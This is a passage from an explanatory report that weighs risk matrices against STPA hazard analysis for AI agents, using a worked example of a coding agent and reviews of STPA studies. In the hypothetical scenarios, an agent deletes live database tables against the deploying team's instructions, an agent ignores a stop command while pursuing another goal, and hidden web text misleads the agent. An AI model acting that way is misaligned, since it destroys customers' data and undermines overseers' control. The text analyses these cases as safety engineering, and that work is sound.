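No risk on the line can be high, because its likelihood and impact would have to add up to more than 1, and on this line they add up to 0.75. The low risks are those with an impact between 0.25 and 0.5. Their size is 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5) at both ends of that range and rises to about 0.141 (0.375 × 0.375) in the middle. The rest of the line is medium, and the risks there are all smaller than 0.125. For example, an impact of 0.7 goes with a likelihood of 0.05, which gives 0.035. Every low risk is therefore larger than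 every medium one. If a low risk is paired with a medium one, the grid always ranks them in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for this effect in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can get from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's requirement. The matrix still sorted the infections correctly into low and medium, although it compressed them badly, with the largest low risk 1,000 times the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. Talbot also objects that hardly anyone uses two-by-two matrices. Cox's small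 grid is enough to prove that the failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure happens.

Likelihood and impact are plausibly negatively correlated for AI agents. A coding assistant can often make small mistakes, such as editing the wrong file or breaking a test, but rarely destroy anything important. Companies strengthen this correlation when they put most of their safeguards around the most damaging actions. Vatanpour and colleagues expect risk management in general to have the same effect.

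But a negative correlation isn't sufficient. In Cox's example, the moderate risks also have a higher expected loss than the frequent small ones and the rare large ones, and for agents the rare large ones may well have the highest. If an assistant's minor errors cost $50 a day, the company loses about $18,000 a year, while a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. Some agent risks are also high on both scales, such as prompt injection in GovTech's research agent. And common mistakes can be serious. The PocketOS assistant's wrong guess would have done little harm if its token had opened only the test system. Agents seem to resemble Cox's example only in part, and an owner would need data on the frequency and cost of errors to say more.

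### Whether expected loss is the right standard

So far, the test of a matrix has been whether it agrees with expected loss, but the blood data show why someone might reject that test. In Vatanpour and colleagues' figures, the Epstein-Barr virus, which was very common among donors, has a risk of 90, and HIV has a risk of 0.1. Few people would want a blood service to treat Epstein-Barr as a problem 900 times as big as HIV, as it would if it followed expected loss.

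Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that likelihood and outcome are not enough to define a risk, because they leave out how the decision maker feels about the outcomes. In Wall's simulation of earthquake costs over 20 years, the decision maker minds a cost above some reference level more than they value a saving below it. The risk counts as significant when the reference level is 20 but not when it is above about 27.8, although the simulated costs are the same.

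The owner of the coding assistant could use this argument to defend the rank reversal. If a loss of $1.1 million would bankrupt the company and a loss of $900,000 would not, the company might sensibly deal with C before A. But the score would be right only by luck, because it would also put C first for a large bank.

Rank reversals can always be defended this way. A risk that is both likelier and more costly than another never gets a lower score, so a reversal always involves a trade-off between likelihood and cost. Range compression is harder to defend. A 24% chance of losing $900,000 and a 6% chance of losing $110,000 both score 12, although the first loss is both likelier and larger, and so worse whatever the owner's attitude to risk.

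### How people read the scales

Even a well-designed matrix has to make sense to its readers. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well people understand matrices in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants answered 18 questions comparing hypothetical flood risks, such as which of two risks had the larger drop in likelihood. The experiments used the same likelihood bands as the coding assistant example, which come from the UK's National Risk Register.

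The first experiment tested four formats on 1,426 people. The average scores out of 18 were 7.60 for a standard matrix, 7.20 for a matrix with square cells, 7.75 for a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, and 7.21 for a short text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, by about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some participants saw bands labelled 1 to 5, and others saw bands labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. The first group averaged 7.61 and the second 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The second group could read the answer off the axis when asked how many times likelier one risk was than another, but a clear difference remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

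Cells of increasing size and a key printed on the axes made much less difference than the wider labels. The best matrix combined all three and averaged 11.05. A text with the wider labels and a separate key averaged 10.91, so hardly any of the benefit came from the grid.

The participants were members of the public who saw one or two risks at a time. A grid may help more when there are 40 entries to compare, and experienced users may read it better. Still, it's worrying that people with the standard labels got fewer than half the comparisons right, even though someone else had already placed the risks on the grid. An owner who keeps a matrix should at least change the labels, which is easy to do.

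Sutherland and Protopopescu also report, in *Which risk should I fix?*, that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. This bias was strongest among the most numerate participants. The paper recommends leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform rather than persuade.

### Different raters, different ratings

A matrix also depends on the people who choose the ratings, and they often disagree. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* describes a study at a large European airline in which 10 accident investigators assessed the same 12 real events. They showed low to moderate agreement on the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk. In a second study at the airline, only 4 of 14 experienced pilots qualified as reliable experts.

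*Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and found that assessors could rate the same hazard vastly differently. The ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state.

Talbot recommends defining the risks and categories better. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean a hacker, a stolen briefcase or a file that an employee posted by mistake, and one rating can't sensibly cover all three. Similarly, a register entry for an agent that deletes a database should specify which database, what access the agent would use, and whether a backup exists. This is good advice, but Talbot goes further and predicts that well-defined entries will lead independent teams to similar or even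 identical rankings.

*A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* reports that describing threats in a more structured way did not make ratings less dependent on the rater overall. The structure seemed to help the raters with the most expertise, but non-experts appeared to do better with the traditional descriptions. A company that relies on its developers to score their own agents might therefore gain little from more structure.

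Any method that needs a likelihood will suffer when assessors disagree about it. If one assessor thinks a deletion has a 5% chance and another thinks 20%, their estimates of expected loss will differ by a factor of four. The matrix adds further distortion by using bands and multiplying ranks, but replacing it with a better formula would not reduce the assessors' disagreement.

Assessors sometimes disagree because a register asks for one impact rating when an event could have several outcomes. If an agent deletes a table, the company might lose an hour of work or all its customers, and two assessors may have different outcomes in mind. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose that forecasters estimate a separate probability for each level of severity. For heavy rain in Sydney, a forecaster would estimate the chances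 of more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm in a day. Each estimate selects a cell in the matrix, and the most serious of those cells determines the warning.

The levels overlap on purpose. If a forecaster treated moderate, severe and extreme rain as separate categories and gave each a 9% chance, all three would fall below a 10% threshold and nobody would get a warning, despite a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. An agent's owner could copy the method by estimating the chance of losing at least $10,000, at least $100,000, and so on. Taggart and Wilke also score the forecasts against what happened, which rewards accurate forecasters. That part would be difficult to transfer, because serious losses such as deleted databases should be much rarer than rain, leaving a company with too few cases to test its assessors.

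### Matrices as an aid to discussion

In his strongest defence of risk matrices, Talbot gives up most of the claims that Cox attacks. He argues that a matrix gets people talking about risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. The matrix informs a decision but doesn't determine it, so it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list if both will get attention.

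This is reasonable as long as the company uses the ratings only for a coarse sort. GovTech's framework comes close to this because it sets separate minimums for impact and likelihood instead of multiplying them, though it still uses bands. But the defence fails when an owner has money for only one fix this quarter and picks the highest-scoring entry. In the coding assistant example, that owner would fix C and leave a risk more than three times as large.

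Pickering and Cowley would rather spend the effort on choosing controls. They cite guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that goes straight from identifying a hazard to deciding what to do about it, and Swedish guidance from the 1980s that reserved detailed assessment for cases where the right control wasn't obvious. Talbot makes a similar point with a leaking pipe that makes a kitchen floor slippery. The leak's risk rating is low, but a plumber costs so little that the company should repair the pipe anyway. A company can likewise adopt many safeguards for agents, such as delaying permanent deletions or restricting a token to the test system, without first agreeing on how often its assistant will make a mistake.

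## How STPA analyses an AI agent, step by step

The draft register by Khoo and colleagues has one row for the danger that the Vibe Coder overwrites or deletes a database, with scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. An STPA of the same danger takes several pages. The analysis below is an invented example of the procedure in Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

Some of the setting is invented too, because Khoo and colleagues don't describe the Vibe Coder's database access in detail. Suppose a company lets employees who cannot program build web apps with the agent. Each app has a test database until it passes its trials, and then engineers give it a live database on the same server. The agent is supposed to work only on the test databases. When it tries to run a command that changes tables, a permission gate holds the command until an engineer approves it.

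### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The analyst starts with the people who have a stake in the system, asks what they value, and turns each answer into a loss. Customers who use the finished apps value their records. The employees value a working app. That gives two losses:

- **L1:** Customers lose records that they need.
- **L2:** Employees lose their work or cannot finish their apps.

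A full analysis would add leaks of private data. The analysis needs L2, even though it may look minor next to L1, because without it the safest design would be a gate that refuses everything.

Next come the hazards, each with the losses it can lead to:

- **H1:** The records of a live app are missing or wrong (L1).
- **H2:** An app's tables do not match the code that uses them (L1, L2).
- **H3:** No usable copy of an app's data exists (L1, L2).

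"The agent deletes a table" is not on the list because it is one possible cause of H1. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of the hazards so that the analyst doesn't settle on one early and overlook the others. "The agent can write to a database" is also excluded because the agent has to be in that state to do its job, much as an aircraft has to be in the air, even though it could lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards, which the analyst can subdivide later if needed.

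The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, which is nearly mechanical. H1 becomes "the records of a live app must be complete and correct". A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if live records go missing, someone must notice and restore them within a set time. This constraint deliberately doesn't specify the method, so nightly backups might satisfy it, and so might a delay before deletions become permanent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* derives constraints for frontier AI by the same inversion. Because each constraint comes from a listed hazard, a hazard that the analyst forgot will have no constraint.

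### Step 2: who controls what

The control structure is a diagram with authority running from top to bottom. Commands go down and feedback comes up.

The deploying team, the engineers who run the service, is at the top. They write the agent's standing instructions, issue its database login, set the gate's rules, and can restore a database from a backup. They receive logs and error reports. The user, the employee who wants an app, is below them. The user types requests and can press a stop button. The user sees the agent's messages and a preview of the app.

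The gate, which for now includes the engineer who makes the decision, approves or refuses the agent's commands. As feedback, it receives the agent's request and a short summary of what the command will do. The agent sends commands to the database to read or change tables, and gets back results and error messages. The database is at the bottom of the control structure and controls nothing.

An arrow in this diagram means only that a controller can give a command, and the recipient may not follow it. For example, the agent might still run a command that the gate has refused if the agent's login allows it.

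To check whether each controller gets the feedback it needs, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst list the controller's responsibilities, the information it needs to fulfill them, and where that information would come from. The gate is responsible for stopping changes to live data, so it needs information about which database a command will reach, but it receives only the agent's summary. The analyst can therefore see a weakness from the diagram before starting to search for dangerous commands, which Leveson and Thomas say sometimes happens.

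Analysts could disagree about whether some arrows are commands or feedback. The agent's request to the gate looks like feedback, but someone might call it a command. According to Leveson and Thomas, mislabeling an arrow rarely changes the result much. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, they won't consider what happens when it is late or missing in the third step, but they will in the fourth, as a problem with feedback.

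### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The analyst checks each command in the diagram against four types of UCA. The table shows this check for the agent's "run a command that changes tables" and the gate's "approve". A migration is a planned change to the structure of a database, usually involving many commands in a fixed order.

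| Type | The agent runs a command that changes tables | The gate approves such a command |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not restore the old tables after a change has failed (H2) | The gate does not approve a restore while an app's tables are broken (H2) |
| Given | The agent deletes tables while connected to live data (H1) | The gate approves a deletion that will reach live data (H1) |
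| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent changes tables before a backup has finished (H3) | The gate approves a change while another change to the same tables is still running (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops a migration when it has converted half the tables (H2) | An approval stays in force after the task it was meant for has ended (H1) |

When people brainstorm, they are most likely to leave out the "not given" row because it contains no harmful act. But an agent that does nothing after a failed change can leave an app as broken as an agent that deletes a table can. The same row shows that the gate, which the company added for safety, can cause a hazard by delaying a repair.

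The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. If each approval covered a single command, the analyst would mark this type "not applicable". Here the gate has an "always allow" button, so an approval can outlast the task.

A cell can also hold several entries. When a command specifies an amount, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider both too much and too little. For example, the agent might delete every customer in a table when the user asked it to remove one.

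Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit at least one of them. An analyst can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee to find every hazard.

### Why the context matters most

Almost all the information in the table is in the context, the words that follow "while", "before", "after" or "when". The company learns very little from "the agent deletes database tables", because users often want tables deleted, and deleting them from an empty test database does no harm. If a command were dangerous in every context, the engineers would leave it out of the design.

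The context also makes the entry usable as a rule. Inverting "the agent deletes tables while connected to live data" gives "the agent must not delete tables while connected to live data", and software can check whether the agent is connected to live data. Without the context, the rule would forbid deleting tables at all, which would make the Vibe Coder much less useful. An entry that names the outcome instead, such as "the agent runs a command that causes data loss", gives a rule that nobody can apply, because the loss is visible only after the command has run.

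The context has to describe the actual state of the world, not the controller's beliefs about it. An inexperienced analyst might write "the agent deletes live tables because it thinks they are test tables". Explanations belong in the fourth step, and including one in this entry makes it easy to forget the others.

The analyst also lists the agent's unsafe commands, assuming the gate might fail. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because STPA is a worst-case method and nobody would deliberately build an agent that deletes live data just because a gate might catch the command.

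### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe command could arise, or how a safe one could go wrong on its way to the database. The handbook lists many possible causes but gives less guidance on how to carry out this step than the third. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that building scenarios "feels ad-hoc" and proposes a more formal method. The analyst writes four broad scenarios for each unsafe command, one for each place where the control loop can break. Here are the four for the deletion of live tables.

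**Unsafe controller behaviour.** The agent deletes the tables even though its connection settings correctly name the live database. The deploying team has told it never to touch live data, but the user has told it to clear out everything and start again without asking questions, and the agent follows the user.

**Unsafe feedback.** The agent is connected to the live database, but nothing it receives makes this clear. The live and test databases use the same table names, and replies from either one don't show which database sent them. In the agent's process model, it is connected to a test database, where deleting tables would be reasonable.

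**Unsafe control path.** The agent sends a deletion command meant for the test database, but an out-of-date setting sends it to the live one. The command works there because the two databases share a login.

**Unsafe process behaviour.** The live database loses the records even though it receives no command to delete them. An engineer once switched on a clean-up rule for a trial, and it erases every record older than 30 days.

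In the last two scenarios the agent makes no mistake, so a company that only tested the model's judgement would find neither.

The gate needs its own scenarios to explain how it could approve a deletion that will reach live data. The most worrying is a feedback problem, in which the approver sees the agent's summary, "reset the test tables", but not the command. The summary is based on the same mistaken assumption that led the agent to propose the deletion, so it repeats the mistake the approver is supposed to catch. In another scenario, the screen shows the full command and its target, but the approver has already accepted forty harmless requests that morning and approves this one without reading it. Doshi and colleagues note that frequent confirmations have this effect on people.

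Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list separate factors instead of scenarios. "False belief about the environment", "shared login" and "approver sees only a summary" each look like a modest weakness, and a reviewer might assume that the other protections make up for it. A scenario shows how those protections can fail together. The agent mistakes the live database for a test one, the shared login lets its command through, and the approver, the only person who could have stopped it, sees only a summary that repeats the agent's mistake.

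An attacker could produce many of the same scenarios. To cover security, the handbook adds one question at each point: how could someone forge, alter or block this command or this feedback? For the Vibe Coder, text hidden in a web page could mislead the agent into treating its environment as a test environment. The unsafe command and the hazard stay the same, so a company does not need a separate analysis for attacks.

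### Solutions before details

In Thomas's method, the analyst looks for solutions as soon as the broad scenarios are ready, before going into detail. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), a related tutorial by Thomas, recommends refining a scenario only if the team has not yet found a solution to it. This saves work when one design change covers many detailed causes. For example, if the agent's login cannot open the live database, the company has less need to list all the ways the agent might mistake that database for a test one.

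When the analysis needs more detail, the quickest way to get it is to ask people who know the system. Thomas describes a real project in which experts took under 15 minutes to explain why a controller might give an unsafe command. For a more rigorous search, the analyst can go through the parts of a general model of a controller: its responsibilities, its decision rules, its beliefs, how it interprets what it receives, what mode it is in, and any other inputs. For the agent, "how it interprets what it receives" might lead the analyst to ask what it assumes when it cannot tell which database it is connected to, since assuming it is the test database is more dangerous than stopping.

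Thomas's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded, the vibration made the leg sensors briefly signal a touchdown. The software accepted the signal and shut down the engines while the probe was still about 40 metres up. An analyst who works through unsafe controller behaviour has to ask why the software would shut down the engines even when the sensors correctly show that the probe is in the air. This would have drawn attention to a missing requirement that the software must not shut down the engines without an active landing signal. Thomas says that the safety assessment overlooked this requirement because it relied on methods that look for failures. The example illustrates the procedure clearly, but the cause of the crash was already known, so it cannot show that a team working beforehand would have found the gap.

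Thomas also lists more than a dozen applications, from nuclear power to software at Google, and reports that each revealed scenarios people had missed. This is the developer's own summary, so it deserves some caution. Thomas acknowledges that the formal method has more rules, takes longer to teach, and may or may not take longer to carry out.

### From scenarios to requirements

The scenarios for the Vibe Coder, together with the table of unsafe commands, lead to requirements such as these:

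- The agent's login must open only the test databases.
- The gate must show the approver the exact command and the database it will reach, and must not rely on the agent for either.
- The agent must not change tables until a backup has finished.
- A migration must either finish or put the tables back as they were.
- An approval must lapse when its task ends.
- A restore must be able to go ahead within a set time, even if no approver is available.
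- An engineer must be able to reverse any deletion of live data for a set period.

Each requirement can be traced to a hazard and a loss. For example, approvals must expire because an old one could allow a deletion of live data (H1), and customers could then lose their records (L1). If someone later proposes removing the expiry because it annoys users, the engineers can look up why it was added.

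The scenarios also help to compare safeguards. Clearer instructions would help with the first of the four scenarios for deleting live tables, where the agent has conflicting orders, but only if the agent obeys the new wording. A login limited to the test databases deals with the first three, whatever the agent believes. Being able to reverse deletions limits the damage in all four, including the one with the forgotten clean-up rule. This count is crude because it treats common and very rare scenarios alike, but it does show that a better prompt is a poor substitute for a restricted login.

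### The same danger in a register

The register's entry describes an agent that changes or deletes files, tables or datasets "without explicit user instruction or authorisation". It lists lost or corrupted information, disruption and costly recovery as the results, and attributes the danger to the agent's ability to manage files and data. The assessor rates likelihood and impact and gives a reason for each rating. The register supplies the safeguards, which are recoverable storage, human approval and limited write access.

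Three of the STPA requirements are versions of those safeguards, so a company that followed the register would already have much of the protection. STPA mostly adds the conditions under which the safeguards work. The register includes human approval, and the STPA analysis specifies what the approver has to see for the approval to be effective. It also covers the case where the gate blocks a repair.

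The register's entry misses some of the dangers in the STPA table. Read literally, it does not cover a deletion that the approver authorised because of a misleading summary. It also does not cover an agent that fails to restore a broken table, since that agent has not overwritten or deleted anything.

Other rows in Khoo and colleagues' draft register cover overly broad permissions, vague instructions, and failures that people notice late because of poor monitoring, so most of the causes in the STPA scenarios appear somewhere in the register. But each is a separate risk with its own score, so a team could drop the row on vague instructions for scoring too low without noticing that vague instructions contribute to the deletion of a database.

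The impact rating of 3 is based on the assumption that the apps stay in the staging environment. The STPA analyst has to ask what keeps them there. In this example nothing does, because the login opens both databases, so the assumption becomes the first requirement on the list.

The row, in turn, contains three things that the STPA analysis lacks. It cites a case in which a similar agent deleted a database, whereas every scenario above is plausible but hypothetical. It includes a verdict that the developers must act. It also gives a likelihood, whereas the STPA output doesn't indicate whether conflicting instructions occur daily or once a decade.

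Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out likelihood. They argue that nobody can know it before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software, and that past data is little help when a system differs much from earlier ones. They also report that people on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely, even though STPA had found reasonable ways for them to happen. This is a good reason not to discard a hazard at the start because of a guessed likelihood, but a weaker reason to avoid estimating likelihood at the end, when the company has a list of requirements and cannot meet them all this month.

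### Where to draw the boundary

Two competent analysts could produce quite different results for the Vibe Coder, mainly because the method leaves them several choices, including where to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. If a cloud provider hosts the database, the provider's deletion rules are probably outside the boundary. The company then has to treat instant, permanent deletion as part of the worst case and keep its own copies. If the analyst puts the provider inside the boundary, the natural requirement is for the provider to delay deletions, which the company can request but not enforce.

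The boundary can also leave out the tools that the analysts use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that people who use a language model to help with an STPA always analyse some other system, never the tool itself. The paper reports an STPA of such a tool, which treats the model, the software that validates its output, the gate for exporting reports and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include a report emailed with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A company that asked a model to analyse the Vibe Coder would face the same hazards, and a boundary drawn around the Vibe Coder would leave them out.

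### How much detail to include

Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail where it helps. The gate in this example began as a single box containing both software and an engineer. From that box, the analyst could see that a wrong approval could be dangerous. To see why, the analyst had to add the detail that the software passes on a summary and the engineer decides based on it. With only the single box, the analyst might have written "the gate must not approve deletions of live data" and ended the analysis there.

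The opposite mistake is to begin with every command the database accepts. Adding a row, renaming a column and deleting a table all change tables, and analyzing each separately would repeat most of the entries. But some changes are harder to undo than others, so a sensible compromise might be to split "changes tables" into changes that are easy to reverse and changes that are not.

### The agent as controller and controlled process

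In the analysis, the agent is both a controller, because it sends commands to the database, and a controlled process, because the user, the gate and the deploying team send commands to it. Barrett and colleagues describe this double role as typical of AI systems, though it isn't unique to them. In the handbook's aviation example, the autopilot receives commands from the crew and sends commands to the aircraft.

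An analyst who treats the agent only as a controller will look for reasons it might misjudge the database. One who also treats it as a controlled process will consider how the people overseeing it might misjudge the agent. Barrett and colleagues list several ways this can happen. People may overestimate the agent and rely on it for a task beyond its abilities, or underestimate it and set up controls meant for a weaker system. A model update may have changed the agent since they last looked. The agent may also act faster than they can respond, so the tables are gone by the time the user presses stop.

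The stop button shows why the analysis needs both roles. If the user presses stop during a migration, the agent may leave half the tables converted, which is H2, even though stopping always seems cautious to the user. "Stop" is therefore an unsafe command in that context, and the requirement that a migration finish or undo itself must also hold when a person interrupts it. Barrett and colleagues also consider an agent that does not carry out a command because it is pursuing a different goal. For the Vibe Coder, this suggests that the stop button should cut off the agent's access to the database, so that stopping works even if the agent ignores the command.

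### Growth as the agent gets more tools

The two commands in the table produced eight unsafe control actions. Thomas's four broad scenarios for each make 32 scenarios, before any detail is added. An agent with ten tools and three commands per tool has 30 commands. If every cell of the table held one entry, that agent would have 120 unsafe control actions and 480 broad scenarios. These figures are only a rough guide, because some cells will be empty and others will hold several entries, but an analysis of this size would take more than an afternoon.

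Combinations of tools are harder still to analyse. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks of agents come less from single tool calls than from the way tools, data and contexts combine, and that people can easily add tools whose interactions are difficult to foresee. In STPA, the analyst has to include such an interaction in the context of a command, for example "the agent sends an email after reading customer records". Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and some accidents involve three or more tools. No analyst will write out every combination, so the result depends on which ones the analyst judges worth examining.

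Leveson and Thomas recommend using abstraction to manage complexity. For example, the analyst could treat email, chat and text messages as a single command, "send a message", and analyse it once. This keeps the table short but hides the difference between a note to a colleague and a message to every customer, so the analyst has to watch for contexts where that difference matters.

The links between entries make the analysis easier to update when the agent changes. If the company gives the Vibe Coder an email tool, the analyst can leave the entries about migrations and backups as they are, but has to recheck the commands that only read the database. Those commands were harmless under H1, H2 and H3, but the agent can now send what it reads to someone outside the company.

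## What STPA has found in machine-learning systems and agents

An invented example such as the Vibe Coder illustrates how STPA works, but is not evidence that the method finds anything useful in a real system. Researchers have applied STPA to systems that contain machine learning since about 2015, at first mostly to machines that move and much later to language-model agents.

### Cars, ships and robots

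Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, searched titles and abstracts for papers that combined STPA, or the accident model behind it, with machine learning or autonomous systems. Of the 144 papers they found, 85 only mentioned STPA in passing. They removed these, along with duplicates and papers that didn't really combine the two subjects, which left 31.

Eleven of the 31 are about autonomous road vehicles, six are about robots and five are about ships. The others include a drone, a crane and a smart television. None is about a language-model agent, although one used ChatGPT to help with the STPA of a vehicle.

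STPA suits vehicles because a car has only a few commands, such as braking and steering, and everyone agrees that a collision is a loss. A coding assistant can run almost any command that its login allows, and whether a deleted database table is a loss depends on who needed it. So even a good record with vehicles would be only partial evidence that STPA works for agents.

It is also hard to tell from these papers how well STPA works. All 31 produced safety requirements, and Qi and colleagues conclude that STPA appears effective for such complex systems. But they classified the papers by things like subject, changes to the method and type of output, none of which shows whether the requirements made any system safer. Seventeen of the papers also modified STPA or combined it with another method, which makes it harder to credit STPA alone.

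Qi and colleagues' main criticism is that 29 of the 31 papers cover only the system in operation, although a learning system's mistakes may come from its training. For example, a car may brake late for pedestrians at night because its developers never simulated that situation. An analyst who looks only at the car on the road will see the late braking but not the cause.

Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the control structure, so that preparing training scenarios and setting the model's goals become control actions. It also treats the model's internal layers as parts of that structure. They try DeepSTPA on an emergency-braking system that learns by reinforcement learning, in which software receives rewards for good actions. One unsafe control action is a developer writing a reward function that leaves out something the system should account for. Another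 is a layer scanning its input too coarsely to pick up enough detail.

Adding the developers is sensible, because a colleague can review a reward function before anyone trains on it. The layers fit less well, because a coarse layer is a design fault, whereas an unsafe control action is supposed to be a command that may be safe in one context and unsafe in another. The resulting requirements, which include varying the training data and replaying past experience during training, are also vague. They are standard advice and much harder to check than a rule against deleting tables in a live database. A company that rents its model from a provider cannot inspect the layers, but it writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools, and it can put those decisions in the diagram.

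Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, extend STPA in much the same way for a highway autopilot. They cover five stages, from designing the training scenes to putting the car on the road, and also look inside the driving model. For example, an incomplete set of training scenes could bias the data the model learns from. They argue that an analysis of the car in operation would have missed most of the problems they found before deployment. This is plausible because such an analysis does not include the people who design the scenes.

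Both teams rate their own extension above ordinary STPA. Qi and colleagues call their extension's coverage of hazards comprehensive and ordinary STPA's partial, but they give no counts. The teams also disagree about the time and cost of ordinary STPA, which Qi and colleagues rate "low" and Kou and colleagues rate "high".

### An image generator analysed twice

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) offer better evidence because they applied both STPA and FMEA to the same text-to-image generator and counted the results. FMEA scores each way that a part or step can fail.

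To learn how people build and use such generators, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people from industry. The lead author then applied both analyses to three parts of the work: preparing the training data, combining the generator with safety filters in a product, and using the product to plan a film. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72, not counting the workshops and interviews.

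| Part of the work | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Planning a film with it | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are equal, but a difference would not have meant much either, because none of the six analyses was complete. For example, the STPA of the training data covered four of the six control actions in the diagram, and the FMEA of the film covered three of the seven steps in the artist's work.

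The two methods revealed many of the same problems. In the FMEA of the training data, the lead author asked how each of six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records or adult images, could remove too little or too much. The STPA revealed many of these problems through the product team's decisions about the filters. Both analyses showed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages could also remove new English words. Rismani and colleagues point out that new words often come from marginalised groups, so the generator might not respond correctly when artists from those groups use them. They knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

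Only the STPA showed what could go wrong between teams. In the diagram, a responsible-AI team tells the product team what to filter out of the data. If these requirements come too late, the product team cannot build the filters in time. This could lead to any of the three hazards on the list: poor images, harmful content, or a narrow range of people and cultures in the data. In the product analysis, the lead author found a missing feedback loop. The product team adjusted the image generator without seeing results from the filters the other team had designed.

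An FMEA could have included the late requirements, because it works on any list of steps and "the responsible-AI team sends its requirements" could have been one. But Rismani and colleagues took their steps from the published description of an image model's training data, which lists the filters. STPA caught the delay because analysts must diagram who tells whom what to do, then ask about the timing of each instruction. A risk register for an agent has the same gap as the FMEA. Its owner can add a row about a security review that comes too late, but the form doesn't prompt for one.

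The FMEA had an advantage too. It gave each failure a risk priority number, while the STPA produced requirements without ranking them.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, that they relied on what people told them in interviews, and that they studied only one kind of system. They also warn that different assumptions about the system would have produced different findings. Another weakness is that one person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The findings might have overlapped less if two separate teams had done the analyses.

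Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research, which is a weak test. A match shows only that the method can find known problems, and a problem missing from the literature may still be familiar to people in the industry, especially if it concerns delays inside a company, which they say companies usually keep confidential. They acknowledge that proper validation is hard because the failures they predict have not happened yet.

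### PHASE, a version for AI teams

The comparison led to PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that Rismani and colleagues present in *From Silos to Systems*. They developed it using three cases: a Dutch project designing a model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project developing software to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the image generator. To learn about the insulin software, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, but for the sepsis model had only one preliminary meeting and relied mainly on a published paper.

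The four steps of STPA carried over with fairly small changes. In the first step, PHASE prompts analysts to consider social losses, such as the loss of privacy or of a patient's comfort, alongside injuries and poor performance. It also has them draw the system boundary around the work of building and using a model, because developers can choose the data but have little control over what the model learns from it.

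The most useful change for agents is that the control diagram can show the same component in different roles in different circumstances. A sepsis alert is only information if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system in effect controls the doctors. A company could create the same situation with a coding assistant by telling reviewers to accept its changes unless they can show a fault. The reviewers would still be above the assistant on the organisation chart but would have much less control over it.

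In the fourth step, PHASE adds loss scenarios in which a model's abilities change faster than the safeguards around it, for example after an update or when people start using it for something new. These scenarios seem less special to AI than Rismani and colleagues consider them, since the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant also followed a change in the catalyst, which nobody had retested. They are still useful to include because a provider can change a model without telling the company that deployed it.

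PHASE also blurs the distinction between hazards and their causes, which Leveson and Thomas carefully maintain. Its worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and one of the hazards it lists is that the developers do not understand how the model makes its predictions. Ordinary STPA would treat this as a flaw in the developers' process model, and so as a possible cause to consider in the fourth step.

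Rismani and colleagues tried the guideline on students in a graduate ethics course and revised it in response to their comments. None of the three cases involves an agent. The researchers also admit that the results depend on the analyst, who may leave out the social factors that PHASE allows them to include. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

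### A calendar agent that gives away a secret

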